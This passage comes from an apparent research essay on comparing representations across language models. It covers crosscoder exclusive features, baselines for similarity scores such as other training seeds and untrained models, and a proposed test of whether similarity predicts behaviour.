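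These results are weak evidence about the effects of architecture. All four models are transformers, and although GPT-OSS is also a mixture-of-experts model, the differences seem to come from training. Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The crosscoder also fills the places reserved for exclusive features however alike the models are, so a comparison of two models that share an architecture but were trained from different seeds would be needed to show how many such features appear without an architectural difference. The results also varied between crosscoder runs on the same two models. The main Qwen feature appeared with all three crosscoder seeds, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared with only two.

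### What a similarity score has to beat

As with shared errors, the most useful baseline is a second training run of the same architecture. The similarity of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba would be hard to interpret without the 0.76 for another seed.

Untrained models provide a lower reference point for similarity. Shuffling the tokens is too weak a baseline because beating it only shows that two models have more in common than unrelated data would. Even when all their parameters are random, two models reading the word "table" each start from a vector specific to that word, so an autoencoder could find matching single-token features in them. Wang and colleagues did not include untrained models, so it is unclear how much of the 0.74 came from training.

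A similarity measure also has to predict behaviour, and the variance recovered in the stitched models did not predict it. To explain a score gap, researchers should measure similarity on the tokens where the gap occurs. In *Zoology*, only 6.4 per cent of tokens required recall, so two models could differ greatly on those tokens and still have a high average similarity.

The 18 small models that Michaelov and colleagues trained to study behavioural phases would suit a test of whether a similarity measure is informative. If it is, pairs of models with more similar vectors should also make more similar predictions. The models include six seeds of each of three architectures, which gives 45 pairs with the same architecture and 108 with different ones, and the versions saved after only ten training steps are close to untrained. The test would need longer texts with repeated names or phrases, since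 the models' predictions hardly differed on single sentences.
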